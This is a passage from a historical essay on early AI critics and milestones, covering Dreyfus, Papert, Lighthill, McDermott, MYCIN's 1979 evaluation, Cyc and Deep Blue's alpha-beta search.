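But early success followed by a long delay could also occur in a field where the work is simply hard. Anthony Oettinger, who had built that mechanical dictionary and then lost faith in automatic translation, makes this point in his otherwise friendly preface to Dreyfus (1972), *What Computers Can't Do*. He writes that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers "rather than as the normal price" of overcoming great difficulties. The tree-climber comparison has the same weakness. People did reach the moon, by a method other than climbing, so the comparison shows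 at most that a particular method will reach its limit.

### The abilities Dreyfus said rules could not capture

Dreyfus needed a reason to think that the barriers were real, and he found it in how people think. He named three human abilities that he believed no digital program could have, and a fourth that he derived from them:

- *Fringe consciousness* is the influence of things a person is only marginally aware of, such as a clock whose ticking one notices when it stops.
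- *Essence/accident discrimination* is the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what doesn't.
- *Ambiguity tolerance* is the ability to use words or deal with situations whose meaning is not fully settled, making them only as precise as the occasion requires.
- *Perspicuous grouping* is the ability to recognise something as one of a kind without going through a list of features, as people do with faces.

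Dreyfus's best case for fringe consciousness comes from a chess player thinking aloud. The player first says that he notices an undefended rook, and only then works through moves and replies, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, which leaves little room for finding the rook by checking every piece and all its possible defenders. The player might have searched unconsciously, but then it is odd that such a fast and accurate search stopped at the rook and left him to finish slowly and consciously, when it could have carried on to the best move. Dreyfus concluded that cues from all over the board had made one area look promising before any counting began, which he called "zeroing in".

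Dreyfus's case for essence/accident discrimination concerns a program for logic problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon had improved it by dividing the twelve permitted operations into "essential" and "inessential" ones, so that it could plan with the essential ones first. Dreyfus objected that the programmers had supplied this division, which is the insight a person needs to solve the problem. The same is true of the ranked differences that let GPS solve the Tower of Hanoi without a false start.

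The best-known example of ambiguity is Terry Winograd's, which Michie (1973) repeats in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. City councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence in one version, and because "they" advocated revolution in the other. Readers know at once who "they" are in each version, but only because they know about politics and people, since the grammar is the same in both.

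All this describes quite well what the programs of 1965 lacked. The inference from this to a limit on computers is much weaker, because it assumes that a machine must do a task the way people do it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by counting out on an enormous scale. It could do that without anything like fringe consciousness, even if Dreyfus was right about how Kasparov found his moves. Today's language models routinely work out who "they" refers to in sentences like Winograd's, though nobody has written them a rule for it.

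### The Mac Hack game and Papert's reply

In 1967 Seymour Papert, who later co-wrote *Perceptrons*, arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game next to the statement from his 1965 paper that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction.

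He was right about the sentence, in which he complained that programs still played badly with only two years left for Simon's chess prediction to come true. But elsewhere in the paper he divided intelligent activity into four areas and placed chess in one of the two that he thought programmers could not master. He wrote that significant developments there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known example was the human brain. Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer. A win over one philosopher is weak evidence of a program's strength, but Mac Hack also played respectable tournament chess.

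Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, used the game to pose a dilemma for Dreyfus. If Dreyfus said that Mac Hack was not a significant development because it was not world champion, then the barrier he had found lay above the level of nearly all human players, and a researcher who hoped only for ordinary human competence was not deluded. If he admitted that he had been wrong about chess, then his way of detecting barriers had failed in the example he had discussed at greatest length, and nobody had a reason to trust it elsewhere.

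The memo is rude and often funny, and most of its arguments are good. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus tended to show that one procedure would fail and then conclude that every procedure would. Dreyfus had also argued that a machine betting on horses must leave out some facts that might matter, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that every human bettor leaves out facts too.

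His most important objection was that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus never asked whether tasks that had defeated the computers of the 1950s would also defeat a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Much of the later progress in chess and in language came from machines whose capacity had grown by far more than that.

Papert was less convincing on whether researchers had exaggerated. He defended Simon against the charge of hiding the chess program's weakness by showing that Simon and his colleagues had published a frank account of it, calling its play mediocre, two years before Dreyfus wrote. But Dreyfus had some reason to be annoyed, because in 1958 the same group had announced that they had "written a program that plays chess", while their detailed paper said the program was not yet fully debugged. A year later Papert made the same error he had found in Dreyfus, when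 he and Minsky judged from the proven limits of simple perceptrons that networks with more layers would be sterile too.

One of Dreyfus's examples has since been tested directly. In 1967 he doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert called this a routine engineering question. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against human players.

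### Dreyfus's four assumptions

In the 1972 book Dreyfus asked why researchers stayed so optimistic. His answer was that they took four things for granted:

1. The *biological* assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with nerve cells as its on/off switches.
2. The *psychological* assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain's hardware is like.
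3. The *epistemological* assumption is that all intelligent behaviour can be put into formal rules, even if people don't follow any rules when they produce it.
4. The *ontological* assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without the others, so that a programmer could in principle list them.

Someone who wants to build an intelligent machine can give up the biological and psychological assumptions without much loss, since a machine may not need to think the way people do, just as an aeroplane doesn't need to flap its wings. The main dispute is over the epistemological assumption. Its defenders point out that a computer can calculate the orbits of planets even though planets don't solve equations. Dreyfus replied that the equations of physics describe matter in motion. Someone might one day write such equations for the brain, but they would not be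 the rules that AI researchers were trying to write, which were about things like chess, shopping, or what counts as a polite answer.

The ontological assumption matters because a program that applies rules to facts needs facts to work on. Dreyfus held that people encounter situations that already mean something to them, because they have bodies, needs and habits, and never meet isolated facts that they then have to interpret. He thought a programmer who tried to write down this meaning as facts would never finish, since the relevance of each fact would depend on further facts.

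Neural networks show the weakness in Dreyfus's position. A network running on a digital computer strictly follows formal rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and nobody has to list the facts of the world for it. So he could be right that common sense does not reduce to a list of facts and rules, but wrong that a digital computer cannot have common sense.

He eventually moved most of the way to this view. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) limited his criticism to programs that use explicit facts and rules. He called that research a dead end but conceded that nobody had proved it impossible. He wrote that neural networks were not physical symbol systems, so their successes supported his side. This is reasonable, but in 1965 he had ruled out digital computers of any kind, and the networks he welcomed in 1992 ran on them.

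### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, was an outsider to AI. Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an independent opinion to help it judge grant applications, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey forms *Part I Artificial Intelligence* of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also includes replies from people in and around the field.

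Lighthill found some respectable work in automation and in computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the research on robots and general problem-solving that was meant to connect the two. He concluded that programs did well only when their makers had put in a great deal of detailed human knowledge about one subject. The field's long-term goal, a general-purpose program, seemed "as remote as ever".

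He singled out one cause, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine things grows much faster than the number of things. This growth is easy to calculate for games. Papert had suggested 7 legal moves per position as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess. A program that considers every move, every reply and so on for *n* turns must then look at 7ⁿ sequences in checkers or 30ⁿ in chess.

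| Turns ahead | Checkers (7ⁿ) | Chess (30ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729 million |
| 10 | 282 million | 590 trillion |

Suppose a machine checks a million chess sequences a second, far more than any could in 1973. It would take about twelve minutes to look six turns ahead and nearly nineteen years to look ten turns ahead. A machine a thousand times faster could look only about two turns further in the same time, because two more turns multiply the work by 30 × 30 = 900. This is why Lighthill thought better computers would not save the general methods.

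The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to a program that examines every sequence. If the program can pick out five plausible moves in each position, ten turns need only 5¹⁰ sequences, just under ten million, and the original machine finishes in ten seconds. A program can also save work without changing the answer. Once it has found one strong reply to a move, it can often drop that move without examining the other replies. In the ideal case, this cuts 590 trillion sequences to about 49 million.

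Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, gave a more striking example from McCarthy. If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? They cannot, because the two missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one white square and one black. This argument works for a board of any size, whereas trying out arrangements is hopeless on a large enough one. Michie also cited DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of chemical compounds. One compound had 11,428,365 possible structures. The program reduced these to 22,366 by applying its knowledge of chemistry to one kind of measurement, and a second kind of measurement left one.

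Lighthill knew that knowledge could limit the combinatorial explosion, but he argued that this knowledge came from people, so the intelligence was theirs and the computer added only speed. Michie's domino example partly supports him, since no program of the time could have thought of the colours itself. But Samuel's checkers program learned through practice to play far better than Samuel, so at least some of its skill had not come from him.

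Lighthill's predictions have a mixed record. He reported a general view that nobody should expect the twentieth century to produce highly general systems that learn from a large body of knowledge, and it produced none. He declined to speculate about anything later. But he also said that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He admired Winograd's program, which could hold a slow conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but expected the combinatorial explosion to stop anyone from extending its methods to wider subjects. He was right about those methods, though language models now converse about almost anything using different ones.

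### What researchers expected in 1972

A poll that Michie published in the same year as Lighthill's report suggests that most researchers did not think a general machine was close, although the quarrel over the report can give the opposite impression. In the poll, 67 British and American computer scientists, in or close to the field, were asked how long it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level.

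Michie gave the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read the values off it and list them as percentages, but the values add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, nobody said five years, one person said ten, 17 said twenty, 19 said fifty and 25 said more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, which was about four years too early if the claims for GPT-6 Astra are right.

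AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the poll seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. Still, only one of the 62 respondents chose a date within ten years. By comparison, the prediction attributed to Minsky in *Life* looks very unusual, and so do the letters Lighthill had received from respected scientists, one of which raised the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s.

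Lighthill and the researchers did not differ much on dates, since about seven in ten of the researchers had chosen fifty years or more. They disagreed mainly about whether the research was worth doing in the meantime.

### McCarthy's reply

Lighthill defended his view against Michie, John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory in a debate at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973. The BBC filmed the debate and billed it as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*.

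McCarthy's main objection, there and in print, was that Lighthill had left out AI's subject, which McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes as how problem-solving works, whether in an animal, a person or a machine. Lighthill had asked only whether the work helped industry or brain science, and so could see no point in a program that stacked simulated blocks. McCarthy also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it.

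McCarthy was right that the field had its own questions, which answers the charge that the research had no purpose but not the charge that general programs had failed. He did not really dispute the second charge. He wrote that someone in AI occasionally thinks of a scheme that will handle any problem once it has the relevant knowledge. He listed GPS among the examples and said belief in it had led to published predictions that turned out wrong. He expected one of these schemes would probably succeed eventually, but asked their inventors to be more guarded in the meantime.

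McCarthy was no better than Dreyfus at guessing what chess would require. He thought master-level play would probably have to wait until programmers could give programs general patterns of play. He also had £250 on a bet about computer chess that ran until 1978, and he lost it when the chess master David Levy beat the best program that year. Programs reached master level in the early 1980s, mostly by searching faster and deeper.

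### McDermott on wishful names

Drew McDermott criticized AI research as an insider. He had trained at MIT and helped write Conniver, a programming language for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he described the habit of using "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of a program after what the programmer hopes they will do. A researcher who wants a program to understand English may call its main procedure UNDERSTAND. The name has no effect on what the procedure does, but the researcher, and then readers, start to believe that it understands.

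McDermott suggested calling the procedure G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding. GPS was one of his examples. He wrote that by 1976 the initials meant "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but that the full name, General Problem Solver, had caused a lot of needless excitement. He proposed replacing it with "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which accurately describes means-ends analysis, the method GPS used.

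McDermott makes the same complaint as Taube, but he also explains how honest people come to make the mistake and gives them a way to check for it. His test allows for the possibility that machines will one day understand, since a procedure with a foolish name might really understand something and would then pass. Turing's game also prevents names from influencing the judgment, because the interrogator sees only typed answers and never learns what the programmers called anything.

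McDermott also objected to papers that described an ambitious program and mentioned near the end that only a preliminary version existed. The 1958 chess program was a similar case. He wanted researchers to report what a finished program had done and where it had failed, and wrote that the field was "starving for a few carefully documented failures". Ernst and Newell's book on GPS was one of the few such reports that already existed.

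## Expert systems and Cyc: the claim that enough knowledge gives generality

The General Problem Solver (GPS) had no information about a puzzle except what a programmer had supplied. In the mid-1960s Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began working at Stanford on DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Michie later cited against Lighthill. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, DENDRAL was the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods.

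Michie's example showed that knowledge of chemistry could reduce millions of possible structures to one. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) points out that, for a similar compound, a computer 43 million times faster could have done the same by blind search, but in 1965 it was easier to ask the chemists how they did it.

They concluded that a program performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", and called this the Knowledge Principle. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules would make a program competent at many useful tasks. In this report's terms, the argument was about performance. It explained why GPS had been so weak, but the remedy was to give up range and build narrow systems.

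### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN is the best known of the expert systems, which are programs built from specialists' rules. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student at Stanford, built it in the 1970s with Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and others. It advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives an example rule: if a bacterium is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The specialist who supplied the rule chose the 0.8, which is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true).

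MYCIN also attached a certainty factor to each fact about the patient. Suppose it was certain of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure about growth in air (0.6). It took the lowest of the three as its confidence in the conditions together, and multiplied this by the strength of the rule:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN closed half of the remaining gap to certainty:

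0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

It chose which rules to try by working backwards from its goal, a method called backward chaining. A consultation began roughly like this:

1. To recommend a treatment, MYCIN had to know whether any organism needed treating.
2. One rule said that an organism needs treating if it is associated with significant disease.
3. Another said that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
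4. No rule could work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

This is much like the way GPS turned an unmet condition into a new goal, and the reasoning is no more sophisticated. All of MYCIN's medical knowledge was in its rules and some tables of facts about bacteria, so the Stanford group could remove it and use the rest to build advisers on other subjects. They named what remained EMYCIN, for "Empty MYCIN". It was general only in the sense that Turing's universal computer was, since somebody had to write new rules for every subject.

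### The 1979 evaluation

An earlier test of MYCIN had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better one. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of the tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial kinds. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed from the same written summaries. The people could use textbooks and take as long as they liked.

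Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received. They did not know who had written each one, or that a program was involved. Each specialist marked every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable, which gave 80 judgements per prescriber.

| Prescriber | Judged acceptable | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
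|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two judgements out of 80, so the study supports the claim that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. All the scores were low because the judges disagreed. In one case, four judges would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

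This was a strong result for its time, and it counts against an objection that Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that people stop following rules as they become experts, so a program made of rules would become competent but not expert. On this task the program did as well as experts, whether or not the experts were following rules.

The test of MYCIN covered only one kind of task, choosing drugs for meningitis, so even a score of 100% would not have shown whether the program could do anything else. It could not treat a broken leg or plan a holiday. A person had also read each patient's records and written the summary that MYCIN worked from. Yu and colleagues claimed only that the program compared favourably with specialists at this task, and wanted further trials in clinics before anyone relied on it.

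### Cholera and brittleness

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy 1984), John McCarthy describes a case just outside MYCIN's speciality. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before that, because cholera kills through loss of fluid and the urgent treatment is to replace it.

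McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually did not detect when a problem was beyond their limits. The second fault was the more dangerous one in MYCIN's case. A junior doctor who knew only about meningitis would probably ask for help with cholera, whereas MYCIN gave advice without warning that the disease was outside its knowledge.

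A programmer could add a rule about fluids in an afternoon, but McCarthy argued that this would fix one case without fixing the cause. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It could not work out that a treatment is useless if the patient dies first, because it had no way to represent a patient dying. It also could not handle anything new. When a user named a bacterium it had no entry for, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response".

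He acknowledged that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, so MYCIN did reasonably well in practice as long as its user supplied the common sense. That is a sensible way to use a narrow system, but it means that part of the competence in any successful consultation came from the doctor.

### What business and Japan expected

By the early 1980s other people were claiming much more for this technology than MYCIN's makers had. In July 1984 *Business Week* announced on its cover that artificial intelligence was here. The systems that had arrived were narrow, such as R1, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment used from 1981 to configure customers' orders. Vendors sold "shells" like EMYCIN, promising that a customer could add its own experts' knowledge and have an expert system. The magazine and the vendors both used the term "artificial intelligence" for products that did one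 job each.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was meant to produce machines with a wider range of abilities. The government began it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason with large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Its planners hoped for machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. In 1983 Feigenbaum, who had been careful in his claims about DENDRAL, wrote with Pamela McCorduck a bestselling book about the project. They warned Americans that Japan might soon dominate computing with machines that could learn, draw inferences and make decisions. Nobody involved said that a general machine already existed.

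### The warning of 1984

Drew McDermott, who had criticized wishful names in AI, chaired a panel on these expectations at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference in Austin in August 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles had failed, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, every start-up had closed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this possibility the "AI Winter". He thought it was unlikely but worth taking steps to prevent.

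Roger Schank, who worked on language at Yale, was gloomier. He described a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies. The developer believed that an expert system contained everything a person knows. When Schank told him that nobody could build that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. Schank feared that large companies would hire people with little training in AI, get poor results and then complain to the government. He included himself among those who had promised too much, because he had told a colleague ten years earlier that he could solve certain problems within a decade and had not solved them.

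John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, disagreed. In his experience, customers were more cautious than he was about what a program might do for them. If a system turned out less useful than they had hoped, he expected them to become better informed, not to turn against the whole field. When someone in the audience asked for other successful systems, he named several but could not say how much money they saved.

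The pessimists' forecast was more accurate. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Pentagon cut its programme soon afterwards, and many of the start-ups failed. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, having built fast parallel machines for logic programs but nothing that could converse. John McDermott was right, though, that the useful systems would stay in use, and companies still run a lot of software built from if-then rules.

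Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, worried that people believed the field needed only more of the same, and that someone would say "Let's run 30,000 rules" and expect the remaining problems to disappear. That same year Douglas Lenat started Cyc, which would test this belief with about a thousand times as many rules.

### Lenat's plan for Cyc

Lenat had become known for programs that searched for new mathematical concepts. He moved to Austin to start Cyc at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had founded partly in response to the Japanese project. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) started from McCarthy's complaint about brittleness. They proposed to overcome brittleness by giving a machine the contents of an encyclopaedia, along with everything its writers assume readers already know.

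Two sentences borrowed from McCarthy illustrate how much knowledge a program needs to understand even a short text: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To infer this, a program needs to know that people react only to events they are aware of, that the dead are aware of nothing, and that news of famous people spreads widely and is especially likely to reach their old enemies. Fame matters here because no reader would expect Wellington to hear about the death of Napoleon's barber.

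Staff had to enter all this by hand, as "frames", which are records of a concept with labelled slots for its properties. The article is unusually clear about how to tell whether the plan was working:

| Goal | How to measure it | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Represent one of each of the 400 or so kinds of article, within a few years | About 10,000 frames, half of them common sense | Rethink the entire project |
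| Capture most common sense | New common-sense entries needed per article fall from dozens to about 0.1 | Common sense may need organising in a different way |
| Employ many lightly trained staff | Speed and consistency of their entries | Possibly the end of the project |
| Finish a one-volume encyclopaedia of 30,000 articles in roughly a decade | Articles entered | Serious replanning, unless nearly finished |

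At one paragraph per person per day, they estimated that the whole encyclopaedia would take about 150 person-years. The 0.1 figure is a prediction about common sense. If the number of new entries per article kept falling, common sense would be a large but finite body of knowledge that a team could more or less finish recording. If it didn't, Dreyfus would have been right that each fact needs further facts to make sense of it.

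Entering facts was only the first stage. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it was supposed to read on its own, and later to make discoveries. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat expected Cyc to cause a renaissance in machine learning, and his colleagues to count him as a learning researcher again in the second half of the 1990s.

### The argument for breadth and Smith's reply

Lenat and Feigenbaum set out the theory behind Cyc in their 1987 paper. When people run out of specialist knowledge, they fall back on more general knowledge or on comparisons with something else they know. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar circuit may think about leaks in water pipes, or just switch it off and on. An expert system can do neither. In their invented example, a skin disease program given the reddish spots on a ten-year-old car diagnoses measles. Their Breadth Hypothesis was that intelligent performance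 often requires using general knowledge and analogies in this way, and so needs an enormous stock of knowledge from every field.

The Breadth Hypothesis was a serious answer to the question of how a system could handle tasks nobody had prepared it for, which GPS and MYCIN had left unanswered. It depended on two further assumptions. One was that the stock of knowledge needed is finite, somewhere between several hundred thousand and a few million items. The other, the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", was that no undiscovered reasoning method is required. MYCIN's success supported only the Knowledge Principle, and Lenat and Feigenbaum said they called the broader claim a hypothesis because they had much less evidence for it.

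Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, replied to Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that they had gone straight from a broad intuition, that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge, to detailed engineering. They had skipped difficult questions in between, such as what makes a database entry refer to Napoleon, and how a statement's meaning depends on who uses it, where and for what purpose. The writers of an encyclopaedia can ignore such questions because their readers already live in the world it describes. Smith thought that an intelligent system would have to take part in the world too.

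Part of this criticism proved right. A statement can be true in one setting and false in another (vampires don't exist, except in a discussion of *Dracula*), so Cyc's staff had to divide the knowledge base into many contexts to keep it consistent. The stronger claim, that a system needs its own involvement in the world, is less certain, because language models have learned to handle sentences like the one about Wellington mostly from text.

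### Pratt's visit and the outcome

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, attended a demonstration of Cyc in April 1994 and brought about a hundred everyday questions. The prepared part went well. Staff had described a small collection of pictures in Cyc's own language, and when someone requested a person relaxing, Cyc found a picture of three men in swimwear with surfboards. It could handle very few of Pratt's questions. One visit is not a controlled test, and part of the difficulty came from translating the questions into Cyc's language. But Pratt's list could test generality because Cyc's makers had not seen the questions in advance.

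The next year Lenat (1995) reported that the project had taken a person-century of work and that about a million axioms had been entered by hand, covering some 100,000 concepts. He still presented sentences with an ambiguous "they", like Winograd's, as a reason the world would need Cyc. The renaissance he had forecast did not come in the second half of the 1990s. Machine learning revived later, through neural networks developed independently of Cyc.

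In 2016 a company called Lucid began commercializing Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a kind of heart surgery) and get a list of candidates for a study, with reasons. This was useful, and many other systems could not supply reasons. But staff first had to add new medical information to the knowledge base and build a new interface. After thirty years of work on common sense, Cyc still needed preparation for a new task, as EMYCIN had.

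In *Cyc*, Liu estimates that the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The labour was more than thirteen times what Lenat and colleagues had estimated for the encyclopaedia, and the number of rules was roughly ten times the highest number of items in Lenat and Feigenbaum's range, so it is hard to argue that Cyc failed for lack of knowledge. Liu adds that the company was secretive, so outsiders never tested the system properly and some of its abilities may have gone unnoticed.

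The assumption that knowledge alone is enough also did badly. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. That search remained a problem, because a general procedure for combining millions of statements runs into Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. Cyc's staff eventually wrote over a thousand specialised reasoning modules to get answers in a reasonable time.

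### Common sense as the hard part

In 1957 Simon chose chess and mathematics for his predictions because clever people found them difficult. MYCIN later used about 500 rules to match specialists at a task that takes years of training, while Cyc, with a million axioms, still had trouble with things most children know. Given this contrast, researchers had little reason to treat expert skill as a sign that a machine was close to general intelligence, and they increasingly looked for common sense instead.

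McCarthy had published "Programs with Common Sense" in 1958, before any expert system existed, so he cannot be accused of changing his standard in response to them. People who had been impressed by experts' skills did change their standard, but they had a good reason. They had assumed that a machine able to do difficult things would also be able to do easy ones, and MYCIN's advice on cholera was evidence that it might not.

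The new standard, common sense, was harder to apply than the old standard of expert performance. Eight specialists could grade a prescription for meningitis even when they disagreed about it, but common sense had no agreed list of tasks and no scoring rule, so Cyc's makers mostly reported how much knowledge they had entered.

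## Chess, quizzes, Go and the Turing test: did critics move the standard?

People who build AI systems have long complained that no achievement satisfies their critics. In *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" would say that it wasn't thinking. In *Quote*, O'Toole (2024) traces the idea to 1971 and lists more than a dozen later versions.

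Some of these versions are only about a label. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter attributed to Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Programs for symbolic algebra began as AI research and later became part of the study of algorithms. John McCarthy's supposed remark that as soon as something works, "no one calls it AI anymore", is also about the label. O'Toole found nobody crediting him with it before October 2011, after his death. Tesler felt that Hofstadter had misquoted him, according to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, and Kasparov later gave the saying as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". A change of label is harmless, but Kasparov's wording makes a more serious charge, that critics throw away evidence.

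In its strongest form, the charge is that people say a task takes intelligence, but once a machine does it and somebody explains how, they conclude that no intelligence was involved because each step is mechanical. Every working machine has an explanation of that sort, so if the explanation is enough to disqualify it, no result could ever count, and nobody would learn anything about the machine from a denial. Turing had noticed the problem by 1948. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes him as writing that one man might consider an object intelligent while a second did not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

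Testing the charge requires comparing what particular people said before a result with what they said after it. An apparent change of standard has at least three possible explanations. Critics may be protecting the idea that humans are special. They may have learned that the task was a poor proxy, because a machine can do it without the wider abilities they assumed it needed. Or the people who now reject the standard may never have accepted it. The poor-proxy explanation is easy to abuse, since anyone can offer it after losing an argument. A reasonable check is whether the machine can do the other things that the task was supposed to stand for.

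### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, an MIT thesis on the match, reports that it had 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Apart from a stored library of openings and some solved endgames, it chose a move in three steps:

1. It followed every line of play to a depth of about twelve half-moves (six by each side), and went much deeper where there were checks, captures or threats.
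2. It gave the position at the end of each line a score, based on some 8,000 features such as the pieces left, the pawn structure and the safety of the kings.
3. It worked back from these scores, assuming that each side would always choose its best option, and played the move with the best guaranteed result.

With 30 legal moves in each position, twelve half-moves give 30¹², or about 531 quadrillion, sequences, which Deep Blue would have taken 84 years to search. It avoided most of this work by alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move once one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. If move A leaves Deep Blue a pawn ahead (+1) even after the best reply, but it loses a knight (−3) to the first reply it examines to move B, it can drop B at once. In the ideal case, this leaves about 1.5 billion sequences, which would take seven seconds to search. The actual reduction was smaller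 but still enormous.

Nothing in this procedure is of much use outside chess and similar games. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov beat an earlier version of the machine in 1996, lists questions the machine could not answer, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever be on a white one, and "What is checkmate?" It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

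### Chess before and after 1997

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the best-known statement of what chess was supposed to show in their 1958 paper on chess programs. They wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". People often quote this to show how far the standard later moved. But in the same passage they allowed that someone might find a trick, as unlike human methods as the wheel is unlike the leg, that would play excellent chess and reveal nothing about human thought, though they saw no such trick in sight. A critic who discounted Deep Blue because it didn't play as people do was using an exception that three of AI's founders had published 39 years earlier.

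They had a reason for thinking the exception unlikely. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had described the two main designs for a chess program, and considered the one that examines every move too slow to be practical. A winning program would therefore need judgement about which moves to consider, and that judgement might be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue was fast enough to win without such judgement, so its victory did not imply ability outside chess. Shannon had also anticipated the argument, writing that a machine with real skill at chess would force people either to admit that machines can think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

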